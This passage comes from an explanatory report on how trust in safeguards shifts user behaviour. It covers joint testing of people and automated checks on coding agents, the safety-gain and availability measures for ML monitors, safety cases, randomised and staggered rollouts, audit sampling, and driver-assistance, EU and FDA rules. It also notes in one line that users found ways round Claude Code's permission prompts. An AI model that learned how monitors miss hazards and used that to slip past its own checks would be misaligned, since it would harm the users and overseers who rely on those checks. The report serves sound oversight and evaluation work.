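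A company can instead start from the lowest catch rate it would accept. If that is 90%, hard hazards can make up at most 31% of all hazards, about six times their share of the test. Readers of the test report can then judge whether a sixfold rise is likely.

Li and colleagues chose an $\alpha$ of 5% for a model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin because that was the smallest racial group's share of patients aged 50 or over. A safeguard's developers need evidence about how people will respond to it. They can start with how people have behaved around similar products. For example, code changes rose after businesses adopted Claude Code's auto mode, although the number of changes measures the amount of work and not its difficulty.

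In a user study, developers can give some people the safeguard for several weeks and compare the tasks they hand over with those of a group without it. People's choice of tasks may still be changing when the study ends, so developers should check whether the tasks are still getting harder at that point and allow for further change.

Which mix of hazards is worst can depend on how much harm each miss does. Suppose a safeguard misses 30% of one kind of hazard, and each miss does 1 unit of harm. It misses 5% of a second kind, but each miss does 100 units. An extra hazard of the first kind adds 0.3 units of expected harm, and one of the second kind adds 5. A mix with a better catch rate can therefore result in far more harm, so developers should rank mixes by expected harm.

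*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* points out that the worst case is also hard to define because groups differ in how well any model could do on them. A safeguard that misses many pedestrians at night may be badly designed, or the pedestrians may be almost invisible. Testing unaided people on the same cases would help show which is true.

### Testing people and the safeguard together

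Harm also depends on how many of the safeguard's misses people catch. Testing the safeguard and the people separately and multiplying their miss rates can give a badly wrong estimate of how many cases get past both when both find the same cases difficult.

Suppose a quarter of hazards are hard, and the invented safeguard misses 8.25% of all hazards. People working without it miss 10% of easy hazards and 60% of hard ones, or 22.5% overall. Multiplying the two overall rates suggests that 1.9% of hazards will get past both. But most of the safeguard's misses are hard hazards, which people also tend to miss. Even if the two fail independently within each kind, 4.6% will get past both:

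$$0.75 \times 0.01 \times 0.10 + 0.25 \times 0.30 \times 0.60 \approx 0.046$$

If people also relax and catch only a tenth of what the safeguard misses, the figure rises to 7.4%, about four times the first estimate.

Multiplying the two miss rates doesn't always produce such a large error. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, it would have predicted that 9.5% of the dangerous commands would get past both the automated check and the testers, and 10.4% did. The error was small because the testers caught few commands of any kind. Multiplying can also overestimate how many cases get past both, if people are good at catching the ones the machine misses. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) therefore focuses on the overlap between human and machine failures, in a case study of computer-aided cancer detection on X-ray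 films.

Testers can measure the overlap directly by planting cases that the safeguard is known to miss and counting how many of them people catch. These should be real misses from earlier tests. If testers instead switch off the warning for an ordinary case, people may find it easier to catch than the cases the safeguard really misses, which would make them look like a better backup than they are.

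The test should last long enough for people to come to trust the safeguard. Testers could plant cases on the first day and again after a month, using different people each time so that the early cases don't make anyone suspicious. A randomly chosen group should face the same cases without the safeguard. Comparing the groups shows how much the safeguard changes people's checking, and comparing the first day with the later test shows whether that change grows.

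Anyone who notices a planted case may start checking more carefully, so each person should see very few of them, and the test needs many people. If 200 people see one case each and 20 of them catch it, the catch rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 15%. Testers must also make sure a missed case can't hurt anyone, as Anthropic did with its planted commands.

Counting how often people step in during ordinary use is a poor substitute for a joint test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, which considers the safety drivers who supervise self-driving cars on public roads. Drivers sometimes take over when they don't need to, and they also overlook dangers that, by luck, cause no harm. As the car improves, they may trust it more and become less ready to take over, while the remaining failures may be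 of a different kind. A fall in takeovers could therefore mean that the car is safer or that the driver is less alert. Because improvements may change both the driver's behaviour and the car's failures, testers should repeat the joint test after a major update, as the simulated car with an unchanged monitor also suggests.

### What a monitor gains and costs

A safeguard can catch many hazards and still be of little use if it keeps stopping safe work. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for a monitor that watches a machine learning system:

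- *Safety gain* is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it.
- *Residual hazard* is how much less safe the monitored system is than one that makes no errors.
- *Availability cost* is how much of its normal work the system loses because of the monitor.

Safety gain and residual hazard are both averages over the cases in the test. They add up to the hazard the system would pose without the monitor.

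Guerin and colleagues tried these measures on a simulated car with a pedestrian detector. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while the researchers disturbed the camera images with effects such as smoke, rain or glare. The monitor stopped the car when an image had too little contrast or when the detector's output changed implausibly from one frame to the next. The researchers scored the monitor in two ways:

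| What the score measures | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in detecting pedestrians | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removed three quarters of the hazard with little downside by the first score, but by the second it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced the car's availability by 80%. Half here means about four accidents out of eight in 53 runs, so that estimate is very rough. But the loss of availability is too large to ignore. It could also affect safety, because people may switch off a monitor that keeps interrupting them, just as many Claude Code users found ways to avoid permission prompts.

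To calculate any of these measures, testers have to know what the monitor should have done, which can be hard to establish once it has stepped in. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that the car needed to brake. Testers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulation. They should also record the driving conditions and whether each error was a missed hazard or a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad show that records that don't distinguish between these two errors can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

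Guerin and colleagues warn that a monitor's results apply only to the system and conditions tested. Their definitions also use the same mix of cases with and without the monitor, so they leave out any shift in cases that the monitor induces. To include that shift, testers would compare the harm people face without the monitor to the harm they face once they trust it, as in the worked example.

### What a clean record proves

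A long record without accidents is good evidence of safety only under similar conditions. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of that evidence carries over when a self-driving car moves to a new city.

In 2013, there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of human driving in the US. A self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence, by a standard statistical method, that it is at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues' method also uses evidence from the car's design and earlier tests, and makes the most cautious assumptions that fit this evidence. With this method, the car needs only 69 million miles if assessors start out 90% confident that it is 100 times safer than a human driver, but 476 million if they start out only 10% confident.

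Suppose the car completes its 69 million miles in city A and the company wants to make the same claim for city B. If assessors are certain that B is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs no more miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more in B, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million.

Past a certain point, a longer clean record in A increases the number of miles the car needs in B. The record may be so good because A is exceptionally safe for this car, so the cautious method gives more weight to the possibility that B is less safe.

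Conditions can also change without a move to another city, as users who were cautious at first come to trust the safeguard. They may then hand it harder cases, so assessors have less reason to assume that the new conditions are no worse. If the assessors had 90% confidence in the original safety goal but at most 10% confidence that the new conditions were no riskier, Zhao and colleagues' calculation wouldn't guarantee any confidence in the claim. The assessors would need to assess the new conditions separately.

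### Stating the assumptions in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Six industries in the UK use them, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how AI developers could write their own. One step is to justify assumptions about the setting in which people will use the system. For a safeguard, these should cover the mix of inputs it will receive and how well people will check its work.

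An invented safety case for an automated check on a coding agent might contain these assumptions:

| Assumption | Evidence before release | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| Users give the agent at most twice as much work | User study lasting several weeks | Task logs show a larger increase |
| At most 25% of dangerous commands are hard to recognise | Commands from the same study | A later sample contains a larger share |
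| The check catches at least 65% of hard commands | Test with 500 hard commands | A new kind of command appears, or the agent changes |
| Users catch at least 5% of what the check misses | Planted commands after a month of use | A repeat test finds a lower rate |

Each limit should leave room for error. If a test of 500 hard commands finds a 70% catch rate, the confidence interval starts at about 66%, so it is reasonable to claim a rate of at least 65% but not at least 70%.

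Clymer and colleagues recommend that a safety case cover a fixed period, with a new assessment before any extension. Auditors should keep checking the argument against new evidence and withdraw approval if the argument no longer holds. This works only if someone collects that evidence and has the authority to act on it. Otherwise, a company under commercial pressure might respond to a broken limit by raising it.

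They also recommend that regulators review a "risk case", which argues that the system is unsafe, alongside the safety case. For a safeguard, the writers of the risk case could look for reasons why people might soon hand over harder work than the company assumed, such as advertising that tells them they no longer need to check.

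## How can the shift be measured after release?

A safety case might assume that users will give an AI agent at most twice as much work as before. Once the product is on sale, its makers can check, but the result may look good or bad depending on what they divide by. In an invented example, 10,000 people use an agent for a year without a safeguard, and 10,000 similar people use it with one:

| | Without the safeguard | With it |
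|---|---|---|
| Risky tasks | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Share that cause harm | 2% | 0.8% |
| Harms | 400 | 480 |
| Harms per 1,000 users | 40 | 48 |

The risk per task falls by 60%, while harm per user rises by 20%. A user with one typical task to run cares about the risk per task, but an insurer who pays for the damage cares about the total harm.

The extra tasks may be worth the extra harm. People did 40,000 more tasks, and there were 80 more harms, or one for every 500 extra tasks. If the benefit of 500 extra tasks outweighs one harm, the change is a net gain, although the people who benefit may not be the ones harmed.

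### What each denominator leaves out

Some of the extra tasks may not be new. Suppose people used to do those 40,000 tasks by hand, and 0.5% of them went wrong. That adds 200 harms to the 400 in the first column, so total harms would have fallen from 600 to 480. A company that sees only activity inside its own product can't tell this apart from a real increase in risky work, but it could ask a sample of users how they did the same tasks before.

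Harm per user can fall even as total harm rises if a safeguard attracts new users. Suppose 5,000 beginners join 10,000 existing users because the agent now seems safe, and the beginners cause 150 harms. Total harms rise from 480 to 630, but harms per 1,000 users fall from 48 to 42 because the beginners do less with the agent. Dividing by the size of a group fixed before release, such as everyone in a firm who could use the agent, avoids this problem.

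The risk per task can also fall because the new tasks are easy. Suppose the original 20,000 tasks now cause harm 1.6% of the time and the 40,000 new ones 0.4%. The average is still 0.8%, a 60% fall, but the safeguard has reduced the risk of the original tasks by only 20%.

### Giving access at random

A company can learn most by giving the safeguard to a random half of its users. The two groups are then alike on average, so a difference in the number, difficulty or severity of their tasks is an estimate of the effect of access. The Munich taxi company and Reddit both ran experiments like this.

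Analysts should compare everyone who got access to the safeguard with everyone who didn't, whether or not they used it. Many people don't use the safeguards they have. MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025) draws on a survey with almost 13,500 responses from across Europe, in which 31% of drivers said they actively switch lane keeping off. The system did especially badly on country roads and in poor weather, so drivers who leave it on may well be those with easier journeys.

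Comparing users with non-users can even reverse the result. Suppose half of the people with access to a safeguard switch it on, and these people do riskier work than the rest. Without the safeguard, they would cause 6 harms a year per 100 people, compared with 2 for everyone else. The safeguard cuts their rate to 4. An analyst who compares them with the people who left it off concludes that the safeguard doubles harm. Comparing people by assigned access instead gives 3 harms per 100 people with access and 4 per 100 without. Dividing the difference of 1 by the half who used the safeguard gives 2 fewer harms per 100 users, which is correct as long as access changed nothing for people who left it off.

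This design measures the net effect on harm, which combines the protection with any change in behaviour. To separate them, a company can add a third group whose safeguard works silently. The opening example has 400 harms without the safeguard and 480 when people can see it. If the silent group has 160 harms, the safeguard prevents 240 when people behave as before, and knowing about it adds 320. If the silent group has 320, the safeguard prevents only 80 and knowing about it adds 160. The silent group isn't a perfect baseline, because people can also take more risks when their work keeps turning out well, even if they don't know why.

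Evaluators need the same records for the group without the safeguard as for the others. One way to get them is to run the safeguard there without letting it block anything. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised a similar idea, "shadow deployment", in a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. According to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the device would run in a live workflow without affecting anyone's care.

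Randomised trials need many people if harm is rare. With 10,000 people in each group, a gap between 400 and 480 harms would arise by chance less than one time in 100. With 1,000 in each, the same rates would produce 40 and 48 harms, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But a rise from two risky tasks per person to six would usually be obvious with a few hundred people, so researchers can detect a shift from records of behaviour long before they can detect it from harm figures. These estimates are less certain if a few people account for most of the trouble, as with the one Tesla driver behind most of the Autopilot lockouts.

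Randomising whole teams is better when colleagues share work. Otherwise, a programmer without the safeguard may pass dangerous jobs to a colleague who has it, which makes the programmer's work look safer and the colleague's look riskier. However, 50 teams of 20 people give less precise results than 1,000 people who work separately.

### Staggered release and long-term comparison groups

A hospital group that can't install a safeguard everywhere at once can choose the order of installation at random. Each month, analysts compare the hospitals that have the safeguard with those still waiting. Any flu epidemic or staffing change that affects the whole region affects both groups, so the comparison shows the effect of installation and how it develops over the following months. Every hospital eventually gets the safeguard, so staff may accept this more readily than a trial that leaves some hospitals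 out. But the comparison is no longer fair if the keenest hospitals go first.

The comparison also ends when the last hospital gets the safeguard, which may be before people fully trust it. Growing trust can also distort the estimate. Suppose a hospital that got the safeguard early has gone from two risky cases a month to six, and the number is still rising by one each month. A late hospital then gets the safeguard and goes from two to three. Risky cases rose by one at both hospitals that month, so an analyst who treats the early hospital as a stable baseline will find no effect. Analysts should compare each hospital only with those still waiting for the safeguard, and report the effect separately for each month since installation.

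For slower changes, a company can release the safeguard to nearly everyone and keep a small random group on the old system. If it has a million users, a 1% group contains 10,000 people. At the rate in the opening example, they would have about 400 harms a year, give or take 40, which is precise enough to reveal a 20% rise among everyone else. The company has to maintain both versions during the comparison. It should also give the small group every unrelated improvement, or the comparison will include the effects of those improvements.

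### How long to follow people

A trial should last until behaviour settles. Drivers with lane departure warnings sped a little more each month, and distraction grew within four weeks among people who borrowed a Volvo. The right length varies by product, since a programmer may see an agent finish 20 tasks in a day, while a driver may go a year without a collision warning that matters. One practical rule is to continue until the amount of work, its difficulty and how carefully people check it have all stayed level for three months.

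The analysis should include people who stop using the product. If people leave after a bad experience, the remaining users will seem to have grown more trusting even if nobody changed their mind.

### When withholding a safeguard is wrong

Withholding a safeguard from some people is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the safeguard helps once people have adapted to it. It is unethical when good evidence shows that the safeguard prevents serious harm and the company could provide it now. A carmaker would therefore be wrong to switch off emergency braking in half its new cars, since the system roughly halves the crashes it is meant to prevent. A company would also be wrong to remove a chatbot's crisis safeguards for a random group of suicidal users. Shadow deployment raises a similar problem, because staff who can see that a serious accident is about to happen shouldn't let it happen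 to protect the data.

Consent only partly solves the problem, because a trial that drivers agree to join could also endanger people who can't consent, such as pedestrians. Such trials therefore need an independent group that watches the results and can end the trial early.

Researchers can often measure the shift while giving everyone the safeguard. They can randomise how visible it is, or send half the users a monthly account of what it missed. This can show how much people's behaviour depends on what they believe about the safeguard, but not how much harm it prevents overall.

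Trials of AI medical devices are rare. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices that the FDA had cleared by early December 2025 to registered prospective trials. Only three devices had studies of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Lunde attributes this partly to financial incentives and the difficulty of running trials at many hospitals, but not to the ethics of withholding a device.

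### What to record

Trials end, and a company that wants to notice later changes needs routine records:

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases, per person and in total | Whether people are doing more | Work may have moved from elsewhere |
| Difficulty of each case | Whether cases are getting harder | A new grading method can look like a new mix |
| Damage that a miss could do | Whether more is at stake | The worst outcome may be very unlikely |
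| Times a person overruled the safeguard | Whether people still step in | Fewer may mean fewer mistakes or less checking |
| Random sample of cases the safeguard passed | Roughly how many hazards it misses | Auditors may miss the same hazards |

The safeguard shouldn't grade the difficulty of its own cases. If a filter misses a subtle danger, it will probably also grade the case as easy, and people will appear to be sending it safer work. A separate model can do the grading if people check a sample of its grades and the company doesn't change the model during the measurement period.

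People overrule a safeguard in two ways. They may allow something it blocked, which can mean that the safeguard raises too many false alarms or that people have become careless. They may also stop something it passed, which means they are acting as a backup. The two need separate counts, because a single total could stay the same while people allowed more of what the safeguard blocked and stopped less of what it passed.

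Many companies would find it easiest to count the hazards a safeguard blocks, but that count leaves out the ones it misses. Suppose a safeguard faces 1,000 hazards in January and stops 900. By June, people trust it with harder work, so it faces 1,500 hazards and still stops 900. A chart of blocked cases would be flat, although misses have grown from 100 to 600 and the catch rate has dropped from 90% to 60%. The number of blocked cases could even rise while safety got worse, if people also sent more of the obvious hazards that the safeguard always stops.

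To find hazards the check missed, auditors have to review cases it let through. If it passed 100,000 cases in June, 600 of them hazards, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about six. From those six, auditors could estimate only that the true number was probably between 200 and 1,300. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 60 and narrow the range to roughly 460 to 770. Auditors can save effort by sampling more heavily from cases that involve live systems or high-risk patients and weighting the results to correct for this. They still need some cases from the group that looks safe, because a hazard nobody has thought of is likely to be there.

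Auditors can suffer from automation bias too. If they know that the safeguard has already passed every case they review, they may skim. Mixing in blocked cases and known misses, with the safeguard's verdicts hidden, keeps auditors alert and shows how many hazards they overlook.

Hospitals face the same question about the clinicians who review an AI's output. Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, a US nonprofit that works on medical device safety, doubts that a nominal human review gives much protection (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). A hospital can require a clinician to look at each X-ray, but it can't learn from a brief glance how often reviewers catch serious errors. It has to decide what reviewers should check, and then audit whether the check works.

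Detailed records also reduce privacy, since what people ask an assistant can reveal a great deal about them. For most purposes, a company can keep the category, difficulty and outcome of each case and delete the content soon after grading the case.

### When to test again

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked makers and users of AI medical devices what should trigger a closer evaluation. There seem to be no standard thresholds, so a company has to derive its own from how much harm it can accept.

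Because the harm formula multiplies four quantities, a company that can accept 50% more harm than it predicted at release can't let each of them rise by 50%. Total harm would then be five times as high. If it keeps each rise below 10%, the total can't go up by more than about 46%. But limits that tight will often be exceeded by chance, so it's better to estimate total harm from the records and set a limit on that as well. For this company, reasonable triggers for a new test might be:

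- Estimated harm is 25% above the prediction, which is half of what the company can accept.
- Hard cases make up a larger share than the worst mix in the test before release.
- The audits can't rule out a miss rate above the one the company assumed.
- People catch fewer planted hazards than the company assumed.
- A kind of hazard that nobody tested appears even once, if it could do serious damage.
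- The company changes the safeguard, the system it watches or what that system can access.

These numbers are illustrative, and a company whose failures could kill people would need stricter ones. Small samples will often set off the audit trigger, but the company can respond first with a larger sample instead of a full test. A product change should prompt a test without waiting for data, because an upgrade can suddenly alter the mix of hazards, as training the simulated car did for its monitor.

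If a company has kept a group without the safeguard, it can check whether that group's work has also become harder. If it has, the change probably came from something other than users' trust in the safeguard, and telling them to trust it less won't reverse the change. Whatever the cause, the safeguard needs a new test because it now handles a harder mix of cases.

Someone also has to be able to act on the result. Schabacker wants hospitals to decide, before they introduce a tool, who has the authority to intervene. According to Health Data Management, this means naming who can override the device immediately, who can suspend it across a unit and who decides when it is safe to use again.

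### What the rules require

As of December 2026, the UN's rules on driver assistance, the EU's AI Act and the FDA's published work on AI devices do not require companies to measure how much trust has changed their users' behaviour. The UN rules come closest because they require yearly figures on some driver behaviour.

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Countries outside Europe also apply UNECE's vehicle rules. According to the regulation's introduction, drivers are more likely to trust a better system and to supervise it less over time, which is almost exactly the induced loss of checking. Cars must therefore monitor whether the driver is engaged, give warnings and eventually stop if the driver doesn't respond.

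At least once a year, manufacturers must report to the authority that approved the car:

- serious crashes they know of that happened with the system on
- how many cars have the system, and how far people drove with it active or on standby
- how often the car responded to a driver who seemed unavailable
- how often the system switched itself off, and why
- the share of the distance with the system active for which drivers had set a speed above the limit the system had determined

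Manufacturers must also notify the authority of a serious crash if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before it. The crash therefore still counts as automated if the driver grabs the wheel at the last moment.

The speed figure measures risk-taking, and a yearly rise would be a reason to look closer. But the list doesn't include how often the same drivers exceed the limit without the system, so it can't show whether the system made them speed more. It also leaves out the distance driven with the system off, the type of road and the weather. The count of unavailable drivers includes only the last stage of a lapse in attention. In the month-long Tesla trial, escalations fell while first reminders became more frequent, so this count could fall even as drivers looked away more often.

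The rules may change as the systems take on more of the driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171* lists changes to the reporting requirements that Germany and the UK proposed in July 2025. It also lists a draft amendment, due for a vote in June 2026, that would allow more hands-off driving and strengthen driver monitoring. Norway's representative worried that the amendment would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

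Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with trust in "high-risk" systems. Article 9 requires providers to assess the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 14 requires them to design a system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life.

None of these articles specifically requires a provider to measure whether users have started to check less or take on harder cases. Such changes often aren't misuse either. A hospital that sends sicker patients through a triage tool may be using it as its maker intended. But performance data is hard to interpret without knowing what cases the tool received, so a careful provider could reasonably treat measuring these changes as part of the duty.

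Providers don't have to meet most of these requirements yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an amending law, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems in the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. According to VdA, a Portuguese law firm, these obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products or serving as their safety components. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those are among the ones postponed, so it will presumably have little effect before the same dates.

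The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A system meant solely for user assistance, automation or convenience has no such function. Because the test depends on the provider's intent, a convenience feature that people come to rely on for their safety could fall outside the definition.

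One new rule on foreseeable misuse already applies. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2026 as the date from which the Act bans certain systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. The ban covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The European Union expects providers to correct misuse that they observe or hear about, including ways around their safeguards. This involves monitoring behaviour after release, but it looks for people trying to defeat a safeguard rather than people who trust it.

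In the US, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused. The FDA goes further for AI devices in its draft guidance of January 2025, which isn't binding. There the agency says that manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after sale, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the coming year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

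In its 2025 request for comment, the FDA named users' behaviour among the things that may affect how an AI device performs, and asked how patterns of use change performance over time. The discussion paper of August 2026 suggests regular retesting and having clinicians review samples of a device's output. Arnold & Porter point out that it also raises the possibility of the FDA accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. For a safeguard, that exchange would make sense only if the monitoring covered how people use the device as well as how the device performs. Clinicians could find the sampled outputs as good as before even though the hospital was using the device for sicker patients and checking fewer of its answers.

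Schabacker said in November 2026 that ECRI has an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use. ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part, and he gave no timetable.
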